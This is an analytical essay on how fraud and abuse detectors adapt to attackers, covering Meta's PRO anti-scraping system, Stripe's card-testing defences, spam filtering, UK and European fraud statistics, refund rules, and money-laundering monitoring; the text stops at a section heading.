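Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gives an unusually full account in *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes PRO, a system for responding to scraping, in which bots copy users' information from a social network, often for later spam or phishing. Detectors first flag accounts that seem automated, and PRO then chooses how to respond to each one.

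On Instagram, PRO had nine options. It could do nothing, disable the account temporarily or choose something milder, such as a warning, a code sent to the user's phone or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for bots). Mild responses make false positives less harmful, since a real user who solves the puzzle keeps the account.

PRO weighs one measure of abuse against two measures of cost:

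- **Weighted scraping requests** are the requests for data that Meta identifies as scraping. A request counts for more if it returned more information about identifiable users.
- **Active days** are the days on which someone used the account. If PRO is too harsh, this number falls.
- **Bug reports** are the days on which the account's user reported a bug, as people may do when PRO wrongly locks them out.

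For each option, PRO predicts all three measures and adds them up, with weights that set how much each one matters. Without the bug reports, the sum is:

harm = scraping requests + w × lost active days

Suppose PRO makes these predictions for one account:

| Response | Scraping requests | Lost active days | Harm if w = 1,000 | Harm if w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
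| CAPTCHA | 2,000 | 0.2 | 2,200 | 2,020 |
| Disable the account | 0 | 6 | 6,000 | 600 |

With the higher weight PRO shows a CAPTCHA, and with the lower one it disables the account.

A budget controller sets the weights. Meta decides how much lost activity it will accept in total. The controller uses a sample of the previous day's accounts to estimate what PRO would have done with slightly different weights, then picks the weights that leave the least scraping while keeping lost activity within Meta's limit. Meta can therefore make PRO stricter or more lenient without retraining it. The method assumes that today's accounts resemble yesterday's.

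Meta also retrains the prediction models every day on the results of PRO's decisions, using more recent data than old data. The training data covered 8 million accounts on each network, and training averaged 3.4 hours per measure on an ordinary processor. Meta can read scraping and activity from its own logs, so it doesn't have to wait weeks for feedback, as a bank does for a chargeback.

For each option, PRO draws a random value from the range of plausible outcomes, then picks the option with the best draw. An option with little data has a wide range, so PRO sometimes picks it even when another option has a better prediction. This serves the same purpose as a bank's approving a random share of suspicious payments, but PRO rarely tries options that are clearly bad.

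### The randomised tests

In 2023 Meta took accounts flagged by its detectors, with each detector's threshold set for 90% precision, and randomly assigned half to PRO and half to the existing hand-written rules.

| | Instagram | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in each group | about 546,000 | about 495,000 |
| Two weeks compared | 25 September to 8 October | 20 September to 3 October |
| Weighted scraping per account under the old rules | 16,700 | 3,540 |
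| Weighted scraping per account under PRO | 6,830 | 3,380 |
| Change in scraping | −59% | −4.5% |
| Change in active days | +1.4% | −0.4% (may be chance) |
| Change in bug reports | +12% (may be chance) | −20% (may be chance) |

The Instagram result is far too large to be due to chance. The Facebook result is less certain, since a difference at least that large would occur about one time in 25 if PRO had no effect.

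Wilson and colleagues give two reasons for the gap between the networks. First, Instagram's old rules were cruder than Facebook's. In the example they give, Instagram disabled an account if any detector's score was above a threshold, and otherwise did nothing. Facebook's rules also considered how new the account was and whether its owner had recently recovered it from a hacker, and they sent less suspicious accounts through a recovery process instead of disabling them. Second, Meta had put more work into PRO on Instagram, then copied it to Facebook with few changes.

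Facebook's version also lacked the warning, the phone code and the CAPTCHA, which may have contributed to its smaller gain, though Wilson and colleagues don't give this as a reason. The 59% therefore partly reflects how poor Instagram's old rules were. A company that already has good rules should probably expect a gain closer to Facebook's.

### What the scraping count misses

Meta's security analysts write the rules that identify scraping, and software expands them. One rule matches requests that carry the name of a common Python programming tool and are for a particular type of data. A scraper who changes that name can avoid being counted while copying as much data as before.

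The same rules applied to both groups, but PRO's responses may have led more scrapers to change their tools and evade those rules, which would make the count fall further in PRO's group. PRO also learned from this count, so a response that made scrapers harder to detect would have looked as successful as one that stopped them. Wilson and colleagues don't report a count made by another method.

The comparison could also exaggerate the effect if scrapers shifted requests between the groups, since Meta randomised accounts and one scraper may control many. Suppose a scraper makes 100 requests through accounts in each group. PRO stops 40 requests in its group, and the scraper makes 20 more through accounts in the other group to compensate. The PRO group then has 60 requests and the other has 120. That is 50% fewer in the PRO group, although total scraping fell by only 10%, from 200 requests to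 180.

The measures of harm to genuine users have a similar weakness. Roughly nine in ten of the flagged accounts were automated, so the average number of active days depends mostly on bots. If the 0.4% fall in active days on Facebook came entirely from the genuine accounts, and they were about as active as the rest, they lost around 4% of their active days.

An average had already hidden a loss of this kind at Meta. In June 2023 its staff noticed signs that PRO was too harsh on people who used Instagram through a phone's web browser. They added a separate cost measure for that group, and the group's active days rose 68% from one week to the next. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

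The experiments also say nothing about scrapers whom the detectors never flagged, because those accounts didn't take part.

### When scrapers got past the warning

In March 2023 Meta let PRO show Instagram users a warning that they had to acknowledge before continuing. In a two-week randomised test with about 804,000 accounts in each group, adding the warning reduced weighted scraping by 15%. PRO used the warning 13% of the time.

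A month later, daily retraining had shifted PRO towards other responses, and it was choosing the warning only 4% of the time. Some abusive accounts had started scraping again almost immediately after seeing the warning, so their operators had apparently automated the acknowledgement or found another way past it.

The two-week average of scraping still fell by 24% between 6 April and 8 May. This is much weaker evidence than the 15% figure because it compares two dates with no control group, and Meta was using the warning on more accounts by the second date. Scrapers may also have had other reasons to do less, or may have found ways around the analysts' rules. The evidence that scraping declined is weaker than the evidence that the system adapted, which comes from the fall in PRO's use of the warning.

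Retraining also helped when nobody was attacking. A bug in an Instagram identity check prevented some users from completing it. Two days after the bug was observed, PRO had stopped using the check, without an engineer changing any settings.

PRO took longer to learn to use a new response. When Meta gave Facebook's version the option of limiting an account to one login at a time, PRO's use of it fluctuated and results were worse than they could have been until about day 31. Over the final five days, there were 3.0% fewer automated requests than in the control group. Scrapers needed about a month to get past the warning on Instagram, so a response that took PRO that long to learn when to use could become less useful soon afterward.

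Having several responses to choose from also made PRO cheaper. When Meta added the price of text messages to the costs, spending on texts fell by 80% in a randomised test, with no clear change in scraping. PRO had evidently been sending codes to many accounts for which another response worked about as well.

### Slowing the attacker's reply

Facebook's engineers were working on the same problem more than a decade earlier. Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System*, described a system that by March 2011 was checking 25 billion user actions a day. They divided an attack into four phases:

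1. The attack spreads before anyone has detected it.
2. The system has detected it but is still preparing a response.
3. The response works, and the attacker hasn't noticed yet.
4. The attacker has noticed and is looking for a way around it.

The defender tries to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two.

To shorten the early phases, Facebook accepted less accurate detectors if they were ready sooner. Stein and colleagues would rather have a false-positive rate of 2% today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, than 1% tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. They describe a phishing attack that the system detected in its eighth hour, by which time the attacker was using newly stolen accounts to steal more. Engineers could add new features and models without restarting the system.

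To lengthen the third phase, Facebook concealed its responses from attackers. For example, a suspected phisher could still see their own messages after Facebook had hidden them from everyone else. To lengthen the fourth, Facebook used features that were hard for attackers to change, as Kantarcioglu and colleagues advise. When phishers disguised their wording, Facebook started checking their network addresses, which forced them to switch to botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and proxies.

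In 2017, Instagram compared visible and hidden responses to services that sell likes and followers and produce them by operating their customers' accounts. For six weeks, it immediately blocked follows above a daily limit on one tenth of accounts. On another tenth, it let the extra follows through and removed them a day later. The services quickly cut the blocked accounts' activity to just below the limit and kept testing the limit. They didn't react to the delayed removals, which undid just as many follows. Instagram went on blocking likes for several months, and the services moved that traffic to networks the block didn't cover.

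A response to abuse can also fail because the attacker makes someone else deal with it. Koobface, a malicious program that spread through Facebook, passed CAPTCHAs on to the owner of the infected computer and warned that the machine would shut down unless they solved the puzzle. Stein and colleagues report that Koobface solved about as many CAPTCHAs as ordinary users did.

The reports don't show how much abuse Facebook's system stopped overall, even though Facebook left some users unprotected as a comparison group to evaluate its detectors. According to The Next Web's *Facebook's cyber security system checks 650,000 actions every second*, Facebook said that spam made up less than 4% of messages and affected under 0.5% of users. Facebook could presumably count only spam that it or its users had recognised.

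### Faster models and new signals

The payment company Stripe faced a wave of card testing between February and August 2022. Card testers make tiny payments with stolen card numbers to find out which still work, then sell those. At the peak, Stripe was blocking more than 20 million attempts a day.

Stripe reduced the time needed to launch an updated model from a day or two to under an hour. It also built a model specifically for card testing, which required a new way of labelling past payments because card networks don't report which ones were tests. Finally, it added dozens of simple limits on how many requests its system would accept in a short time, and these alone blocked nearly 40 million test payments.

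Stripe says it blocked an additional 400 million fraudulent payments that year and halved the number of card-testing attacks that got through, without wrongly blocking more legitimate payments. The 400 million depends on how much the criminals attacked and how good the defence was. It would equal only 20 days at the peak rate. The halving is more informative, but Stripe doesn't explain how it counted the attacks it had missed.

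A newer Stripe model examines each payment together with recent activity by the same buyer, card, device and merchant. According to *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Stripe's Emily Sands, the model raised the detection rate for card testing from 59% to 97%, which would mean that the share of attacks missed fell from 41% to 3%. The Stack gives the improvement as 64%, which is the relative increase from 59 to 97, and says that it applied to attacks on large businesses. Neither account gives a false-positive rate, and since card networks provide no labels, the 97% can only refer to attacks that Stripe identified in some way.

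Stripe also chooses between responses much as PRO does. *Optimizing payments at scale* explains that Stripe estimates the expected profit from each option, such as approving the payment, blocking it or asking the cardholder's bank to confirm the buyer's identity. If a card used in an approved payment turns up in a confirmed fraud a few hours later, Stripe can refund the earlier payment before anyone disputes it.

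Stripe says these methods reduce fraud by 38% on average while blocking fewer than 0.05% of legitimate payments. It doesn't give a baseline for the 38%. The 0.05% figure seems to leave out customers who give up during an identity check, since nobody blocked them. Stripe notes that many such checks fail in the United States.

Email providers have had to find new signals because spammers disguise their text. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes how spammers began putting messages inside images in 2005. Filters began to recognise known images and read the text in new ones. Spammers then added random noise, which made the images look rather like CAPTCHAs. In response, researchers trained detectors on the visual patterns. Image spam later declined, but spammers kept inventing other tricks.

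Besides hiding invisible code inside words, as Fawcett found, spammers try to evade filters by replacing letters with similar-looking ones from other alphabets. Google responded by adding RETVec to Gmail, a new way of turning text into numbers that copes better with altered spelling and works in every language. Google (2023) says RETVec improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38%, reduced false positives by 19.4% and cut the computing needed by 83%.

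Google doesn't give the rates before and after. If recall rose by 38% of its earlier value, it was at most about 72% before, since recall can't exceed 100%. That seems low for Gmail as a whole, so the figure may cover only one of its classifiers or a difficult subset of mail. It's also unclear how long the gain lasted once spammers noticed the change.

### Human analysts and unpublished failures

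All of these systems depend on people to notice new kinds of attack. Analysts wrote the rules that PRO learns from, and employees noticed its effect on mobile users. According to SBS, Facebook's 2011 system could act without human approval, but a team of 30 oversaw it. Facebook's *My first year fighting spam* (2012) describes a separate team that worked on the most urgent attacks and built further defences when there were fewer urgent attacks.

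Companies also use people for decisions where mistakes are serious. *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Pohl and colleagues, 2011) explains that Google combined automatic and partly manual methods to block harmful advertisements, because missed cases and false positives were both serious errors. At Stripe, people help decide which payments count as card testing. American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam* reports that these labels go straight into rapid retraining.

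An analyst's idea doesn't always improve the model. Stripe's *How we built it* describes a feature indicating whether a business was under a distributed attack. It helped less than the engineers expected, because the model had already learned to recognise such attacks from other data.

It is hard to know how much each of these practices contributed. Only Meta published randomised results for individual changes, and even PRO's main test compared a whole new system with the old rules. The detectors retrained throughout that experiment, but both groups used them, so the result doesn't show how much retraining helped.

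The published cases are also skewed towards successes. All seven of PRO's authors worked at Meta, and Meta agreed to its publication. Stripe has commercial reasons to advertise successes, and any company has a security reason to hide weaknesses that attackers could still use. A detector that attackers permanently defeated would probably never appear in this literature. These reports therefore show that companies can sometimes keep up with attackers who adapt, but not how often they fail to.

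Stripe could publish more than it does. It says it runs dozens of experiments a week on the wording and format of the messages it sends to banks, and that even small effects become clear within hours. Fraud is harder to measure because Stripe can't see whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent, a problem known as selective labels that it discussed in the talk *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, listed on PyVideo. Approving a small random share of payments gets around this.

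### How much malicious email AI writes

Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda examined malicious and unwanted emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They couldn't know for certain whether a person or an AI wrote a given email, so they used detectors of AI-written text. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), they checked the detectors on emails sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, assuming that people had written nearly all of them. If a detector labelled one of those emails as AI-written, it was probably a false positive.

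Researchers estimated that by April 2025, language models had written at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise messages they studied. In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as a manager or supplier to obtain money. AI use had risen steadily in both since ChatGPT's release, but much faster in spam.

The estimate could be wrong if human writing has changed since 2022. For example, a false-positive rate measured on old emails may not hold for people who have picked up phrases from chatbots. Detectors of AI text can suffer from concept drift, just as fraud detectors do.

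The study also can't show whether AI-written email gets past filters more often, because it includes only emails that Barracuda detected. Suppose AI writes 600 of every 1,000 malicious emails, and the filter catches 70% of the AI-written emails and 95% of the human-written ones. It would catch 420 AI-written emails and 380 human-written ones, so AI would account for about 53% of the caught emails but 90% of the missed ones (180 of 200). A filter that caught both types equally well could produce the same 53% if AI wrote 53% of all malicious email.

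The study's lead author, Hao, nevertheless says in a Columbia Engineering article that AI makes spam harder to detect, because attackers mostly use it to remove typos and grammatical errors while their strategies stay the same. This is plausible, since some filters check for such errors, but the study didn't test it.

Laboratory results conflict on whether rewriting messages with a language model helps them evade spam filters. Rewriting spam this way got up to 73.7% of messages past SpamAssassin, while replacing words using a dictionary got at most 0.4% past it. In the test by Chen and colleagues, however, SpamAssassin's score improved when a language model rewrote phishing messages freely. The outcome seems to depend on the messages and how the model rewrites them.

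Better writing alone may not make people click more often either. Czybik and colleagues found that personalised phishing had about the same advantage over generic phishing whether a person or a language model had written the generic version. The share of malicious email that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to how much harm AI adds. The harm depends more on how many attackers use AI to research their targets, which the 51% figure doesn't measure.

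## National loss figures and the movement of fraud to weaker points

Companies rarely publish the failures of their fraud detectors, but national statistics include the resulting losses. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, collects UK fraud figures from its members. According to its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025, 4% more than in 2024. The number of recorded cases rose 11% to 4.06 million.

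The total combines two kinds of fraud. In unauthorised fraud, someone other than the account holder makes the payment, for instance with a stolen card number. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a fraudster tricks the account holder into sending the money. APP fraud is harder for a bank's detector to catch, because the real customer logs in on their usual phone and wants the payment to go through.

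| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised losses (£m) | 784 | 730 | 727 | 709 | 744 | 703 |
| APP losses (£m) | 421 | 583 | 485 | 460 | 484 | 576 |
| Total losses (£m) | 1,205 | 1,314 | 1,212 | 1,168 | 1,228 | 1,280 |
| Cases (millions) | 3.07 | 3.11 | 2.99 | 2.97 | 3.68 | 4.06 |

In 2025 losses from unauthorised fraud fell 5%, while losses from authorised push payment (APP) fraud rose 19%. The losses include money that banks later recovered or refunded. A case means one card or account, so a person who loses money on two cards counts as two cases.

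UK Finance also revises earlier years' figures, sometimes by a lot. When the 2024 figures first came out, Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* reported that APP cases had fallen by 20%. In the revised series, they fell by 0.4%, and total losses for 2024 are £1.23 billion instead of £1.17 billion. Total losses for 2025 are 9% higher than the original 2024 figure but 4% higher than the revised one.

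### What the 70p leaves out

Banks report that they stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p in every £1 that criminals attempted to steal:

1.68 / (1.68 + 0.70) = about 0.70

This calculation leaves out APP fraud, the kind that is growing, because UK Finance publishes no total for the scam payments that banks stopped. If banks had stopped none, the figure for all payment fraud would be 57p. The true figure must be higher, because one scheme, in which branch staff call the police about suspected scams, prevented losses of £58.8 million in 2025.

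The amount stopped is also harder to measure than the amount lost. If a thief tries the same card at five shops, banks might count one attempted fraud or five, and some blocked payments may have been genuine. UK Finance doesn't explain how banks deal with either problem.

The 70p figure can also change for reasons that have little to do with most customers. The value of fraud stopped rose by £171 million in 2025, and cheques accounted for £54 million of that, although only 795 cheque frauds succeeded that year. The same calculation gives 69p for 2019, when banks stopped £551 million of cheque fraud, and 62p for 2022. The figure for cards improved more steadily, from 61p in 2016 to 69p in 2025.

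### A decade of card fraud

Fraudsters took 8.4p of every £100 spent on UK cards in 2016 and 5.7p in 2025, about a third less. Total card fraud losses fell by only 4%, from £618 million to £595 million, so most of the improvement came from growth in card spending, which these figures imply was about 40%.

The yearly ratios before 2020 are less reliable. Between 2018 and 2019 the published ratio rose by 20% while losses fell by 8%, which would mean card spending had dropped by almost a quarter in one year. The table may contain an error, but only a large one would remove the fall over the whole decade.

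Although losses were fairly stable, far more people had to deal with fraud. Compared with 2018, the peak year for card losses, losses in 2025 were 11% lower, but there were 44% more cases. The average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. UK Finance attributes the fall partly to one-time passcodes, which banks send to customers' phones to confirm payments. Criminals can still talk customers into revealing a code, but they apparently get less money each time.

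This resembles the threshold games of Dritsoula and Roussillon, in which the defender flags large frauds more often, so small ones are more likely to get through. However, cheaper online purchases could also lower the average. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern in payments that customers start through another company's app. Fraud cases became more frequent in the first quarter of 2026, but the average loss fell to £676.

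### The European figures

The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank publish a joint series on payment fraud in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. According to EBA (2025), fraud rose from €3.4 billion in 2022 to €3.5 billion in 2023 and €4.2 billion in 2024. As a share of all payments by value, it stayed at around 0.002%. Because that figure is rounded, the share could have risen by half, from 0.0016% to 0.0024%, without changing it.

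The European rate is much lower than the UK card rate of 0.057% mainly because it includes bank transfers, which are often very large. The Paypers' *The ECB and EBA report reveals EUR 4.3 billion in fraud payments* gives fraud rates for the first half of 2023 of 0.031% by value for cards and 0.001% for credit transfers. A country could therefore lower its overall rate just by making more large transfers.

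The growth in Europe's fraud losses, like the UK's, has come largely from transfers. A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* says that fraudulent credit transfers rose 24% in 2024 to €2.5 billion, while card fraud rose 4% to €1.3 billion. The EBA's press release gives different growth rates for losses, 16% for transfers and 29% for cards, so the trend for cards is less clear.

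Since 2020 EU law has required two proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to a phone, for many electronic payments (a rule called strong customer authentication). The rate of card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law doesn't require this. Fraudsters may have moved to those payments because they are less well defended, or payments to distant sellers may be riskier anyway. A comparison at one point in time can't separate the two explanations.

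### Bounded losses and the effect of AI

In each year from 2020 to 2025, total UK fraud losses were within 7% of their six-year average of £1.23 billion. This is good evidence that known losses can stay bounded while criminals keep attacking and changing their methods, but it doesn't show that the contest has reached an equilibrium. In Dalvi's repeated spam game, too, the filter kept working reasonably well while the spammer cycled through the same disguises.

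The totals also leave out fraud that victims never notice or report, and the cost of keeping losses down. If a country's banks doubled their spending on fraud prevention each year to hold losses steady, its line on this graph would be flat.

None of these series records whether a criminal used AI. UK losses fell by 4% in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, then rose in 2024 and 2025. AI may have helped fraudsters even while losses fell, since it could have helped banks by a similar amount. The later rise may have had other causes, because payment habits and refund rules changed over the same years. To estimate AI's effect, researchers would need to know which frauds involved AI, or to compare similar groups of customers who faced different amounts of it.

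### From impersonation to investment scams

Total losses can stay within a limited range while large amounts of fraud shift from one type to another. UK Finance's breakdown of APP fraud by category suggests that attackers may be moving from blocked methods to less well defended ones, which is called displacement.

In one group of scams, the victim wants to pay someone real, and the criminal diverts the money. A house buyer might get an email that seems to be from their solicitor, giving new account details. This group also includes false invoices and scams in which the criminal poses as the victim's bank, the police or a company's chief executive. In the other group, the victim pays the person or firm they meant to pay, but the goods, investment or romance is fake.

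| APP losses (£m) | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted payments | 220 | 284 | 241 | 198 | 160 | 139 |
| Fake goods, investments, romances and fees | 200 | 299 | 245 | 262 | 324 | 437 |

In 2025 losses from invoice scams and from both kinds of impersonation were the lowest since comparable data began in 2020, while losses from purchase, investment and romance scams were the highest.

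Banks have better defences against the first group. Before a transfer, the bank can check whether the name the customer typed matches the name on the receiving account. This may expose the false solicitor, but a fake wine-investment firm can open an account in its own name and pass the check. Victims of investment scams are also likely to ignore warnings, and often start with small payments that don't look unusual. Romance scams involve 9.7 payments on average.

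Between 2021 and 2025, losses from diverted payments fell by £145 million and losses from the other group rose by £138 million. Fraudsters may have moved from one to the other, but these figures alone don't show that they did. In UK Finance's summary, BioCatch, a security company that helped produce the report, says that criminals have shifted from hacking systems to manipulating people.

The yearly changes fit this explanation less well. In 2022 losses fell in both groups. In 2025 losses from diverted payments fell by £21 million, and losses from criminals breaking into people's online, mobile or telephone banking fell by £39 million, while losses in the other group rose by £113 million. Even if all £60 million moved to the growing scams, it would account for just over half of the rise, unless the fraudsters earned more after they switched.

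Growth in online shopping could explain part of the shift. Purchase scams rose from 84,000 cases in 2020 to 176,000 in 2025, as they might if people bought more online and fraudsters changed nothing. But that growth doesn't explain the fall in impersonation scams, which UK Finance attributes to warnings and public campaigns.

Late reporting makes the timing of the losses unreliable. UK Finance counts a scam in the year when the bank closes the claim, and one claims company's evidence suggests that victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them. Many of the losses recorded for 2025 must therefore come from 2024 or earlier, so they can't be a reaction to anything banks did in 2025.

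Changes in the refund rules may also have encouraged more victims to report scams. Victims of purchase scams got back 62% of their losses in 2024 and 78% in 2025, so reporting a small loss became more worthwhile.

Displacement probably accounts for some of the shift, but the categories can't show how much because they track payments rather than the people behind them. Nobody knows how many of the people who now sell fake investments used to pose as bank staff.

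### When banks have to pay

The refund rules offer a better test because they cover some payments and not others. Since October 2024, UK banks and payment firms have had to refund most victims of APP fraud up to £85,000. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half, so the receiving bank now owes up to £1,000 for a £2,000 scam. Previously it generally owed nothing, so it had much less reason to look for fraudsters among its customers.

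Before the change, many large banks belonged to a voluntary refund code. Members refunded 68% of their customers' APP losses in 2023, compared with 17% at most other firms. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which introduced the new rules, commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) to study their first year.

Firms told Frontier they had improved their detectors partly because they would otherwise have to pay. One firm outside the old code called the rules "the main driver behind the investment" in new machine-learning models, holds on risky payments and better checks on incoming money. It said its losses were about half its forecast.

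Frontier estimates that the value of scams covered by its measure fell by 21%, or £73 million a year, compared with the last nine months of 2023. It also fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent, so a drop in payments doesn't explain the result. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%.

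The PSR treats this pattern as a clear sign that the incentives are working. The pattern supports that view, but firms with unusually high fraud in one period often have less in the next even if nobody intervenes. The rules also applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group.

Frontier's 21% fall and UK Finance's 19% rise are compatible because they measure different things. UK Finance compares 2025 with 2024, counts each scam when the bank closes the claim, and includes businesses and international payments. Frontier dates each scam by when the victim sent the money and counts only domestic payments by consumers, charities and very small businesses. To compare periods fairly, it also leaves out scams that victims took more than six months to report.

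Counting only losses reported within six months could hide displacement. Suppose criminals steal £100 million a year, and victims report £80 million of it within six months. If criminals then move £17 million from quick scams to slow ones, Frontier's measure falls by 21%, from £80 million to £63 million, although victims still lose £100 million. UK Finance (2026) objects that the evaluation under-reports romance and investment scams for this reason. Frontier says it can't yet draw conclusions about slow scams. If losses to slow scams fell as much as losses to other scams, the total reduction would be £91 million.

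The signs that fraud moved to payments outside the rules are stronger. International APP fraud against personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after three fairly stable years. If the rules caused all of that £39 million rise, it offset more than half of the £73 million reduction. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which the rules also exclude, rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though they were already growing in 2023 and more people were buying cryptocurrency.

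A fraudster gains nothing directly when a victim gets no refund, so the rules would push fraud abroad only if they made domestic payments harder to exploit than international ones. That may have happened, although Frontier found that banks had added checks to international and cryptocurrency payments too. In UK Finance's figures, more than half of the rise in international APP fraud came in 2024, when the rules were in force for less than three months. Fraudsters may have been reacting to banks' earlier preparations, but the rise could also have causes unrelated to the rules.

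Displacement affects whether the policy was worth its cost. Frontier estimates that firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims and administration, which is less than the £73 million reduction. When it also counts the likely fall in slow scams and the whole rise in international fraud, it puts the net benefit at between −£4 million and £8 million. Frontier still thinks the rules were probably worthwhile, because fraud might have grown without them.

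It is unclear from later figures whether the improvement lasted. Refunds under the rules reached a record £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026). That could mean more fraud, but banks were also starting to receive claims for slow scams that began after October 2024. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that the regulator plans to consult on the rules in December 2026.

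Liability varies much more across Europe. PwC Legal reports that customers bore about 85% of losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024 and 38% of losses from card fraud. For cards, the customers' share ranged from 12% in one country to over 87% in another. Researchers could use these differences to test whether banks that bear more of the losses prevent more fraud, but the countries also differ in many other ways.

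UK banks want technology companies to pay as well, because 66% of APP cases in 2025 started online. That share has fallen from 78% in 2022, but the share with no known origin rose from 1% to 11% over the same period, so online scams may not have become less common.

### How certain Meta had to be

Online platforms generally don't have to refund people who lose money to scams advertised on them. According to internal documents that Reuters obtained and described in a November 2025 story (in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*), Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems rated fraud at least 95% certain. It charged suspects below that threshold more for ads, to discourage them.

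A threshold of 95% makes sense only if wrongly banning an honest advertiser costs far more than keeping a fraudulent one. If p is the probability of fraud, a company that wants to minimise its own costs should ban when:

p × (cost of keeping a scammer) > (1 − p) × (cost of banning an honest advertiser)

A 95% threshold for banning advertisers is best only if a wrongful ban costs the company 19 times as much as keeping a scammer. Suppose a wrongful ban costs $1,900 and keeping a scammer costs $100 in complaints and lost trust. If the company also had to pay $1,800 to the victims of each scammer it kept, the two costs would be equal and the best threshold would fall to 50%. The company would then ban many more advertisers with the same detector.

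According to other documents, Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, about $135 million.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view of the company's approach. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, and said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that tests of the higher prices had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced revenue. Reuters doesn't quote him disputing the 95% threshold.

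Meta's level of effort seems to have mattered in China, where it sells advertisements aimed at users abroad. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. The figures have no control group, but they suggest Meta could have kept the share lower than it did.

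Taiwan provides the most direct evidence of displacement. After its government required Meta to verify the identity of all advertisers there, the company found that its algorithms showed the advertisements it blocked in Taiwan more often to users in other countries, where the rules were weaker. The fraudsters didn't have to adapt, because many had already chosen to advertise in several countries. Taiwan's government reported that investment scam advertisements fell by 96%, but that figure leaves out the people who saw them elsewhere.

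In Japan, Meta also affected the evidence that officials used to judge it. Regulators were searching its public ad library for scams, so staff found the most common searches, repeated them and deleted the fraudulent results. According to the documents, the aim was to make such content "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Stone said this was not misleading, since the deleted ads also disappeared from Meta's platforms. But the searches no longer gave a fair sample of the remaining ads, because Meta had removed the scams that regulators were most likely to find.

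## Money-laundering monitoring, where overseers get little feedback

Loss statistics exist because fraud victims notice that their money is gone. Money launderers move criminal money between accounts to hide where it came from. Both the sender and the recipient want these payments to go through, so usually nobody complains if a bank's detector misses them. Banks get labels for card fraud late and only for some payments, but they never get most of the labels for money laundering.

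Banks have to look for money laundering. When a US bank finds suspicious activity, it must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The bank seldom learns whether the report was right.

### From alert to report

The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, from its 2024 case against TD Bank, describes how a large bank gets from a payment to a report:

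1. Software compares transactions with a set of rules, which banks call scenarios. One might look for more than $10,000 in deposits over five days.
2. If the transactions match a rule, the software creates an alert.
3. An analyst decides whether the activity is really suspicious.
4. If it is, the analyst passes the case on for further investigation, or the bank files a report.

A machine-learning model can replace the rules in the first step. The third step differs most from card fraud, because the bank has no honest cardholder to ask. It can question a suspected launderer about a payment, but a launderer has a strong reason to lie.

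A commonly cited figure is that as many as 95% of money-laundering alerts are false, which would mean a precision as low as 5%. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha* repeats the figure from an academic study of industry views, so it isn't an official count. An alert presumably counts as false when an analyst closes it, so the figure measures how often analysts disagree with the software. Some of the closed alerts may have involved real launderers.

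Official figures on what happens to the reports are equally scarce. According to *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the reports are, so FinCEN can't tell the banks. An earlier GAO audit with the same main title found that the Treasury and some agencies did measure things like how many reports led to investigations, but didn't regularly pass the results on.

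The firmest figure covers a different kind of report, which banks must file for every cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not. GAO found that law enforcement used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. The rate could be much higher for suspicious activity reports, since banks have already picked those out. The figure also doesn't show how many of the accessed reports helped.

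A bank that wants to train a detector may therefore have little data except its own past reports. Suppose 100 accounts are laundering money and analysts have reported 50 of them, all for unusual cash deposits. A new detector flags 45 of those 50 and none of the other 50. The bank will calculate a recall of 90%, although the true figure is 45%. If analysts have always overlooked some method of laundering, the detector will learn to treat that method as innocent, and the test won't reveal the mistake because it uses the same labels.

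### Project Hertha

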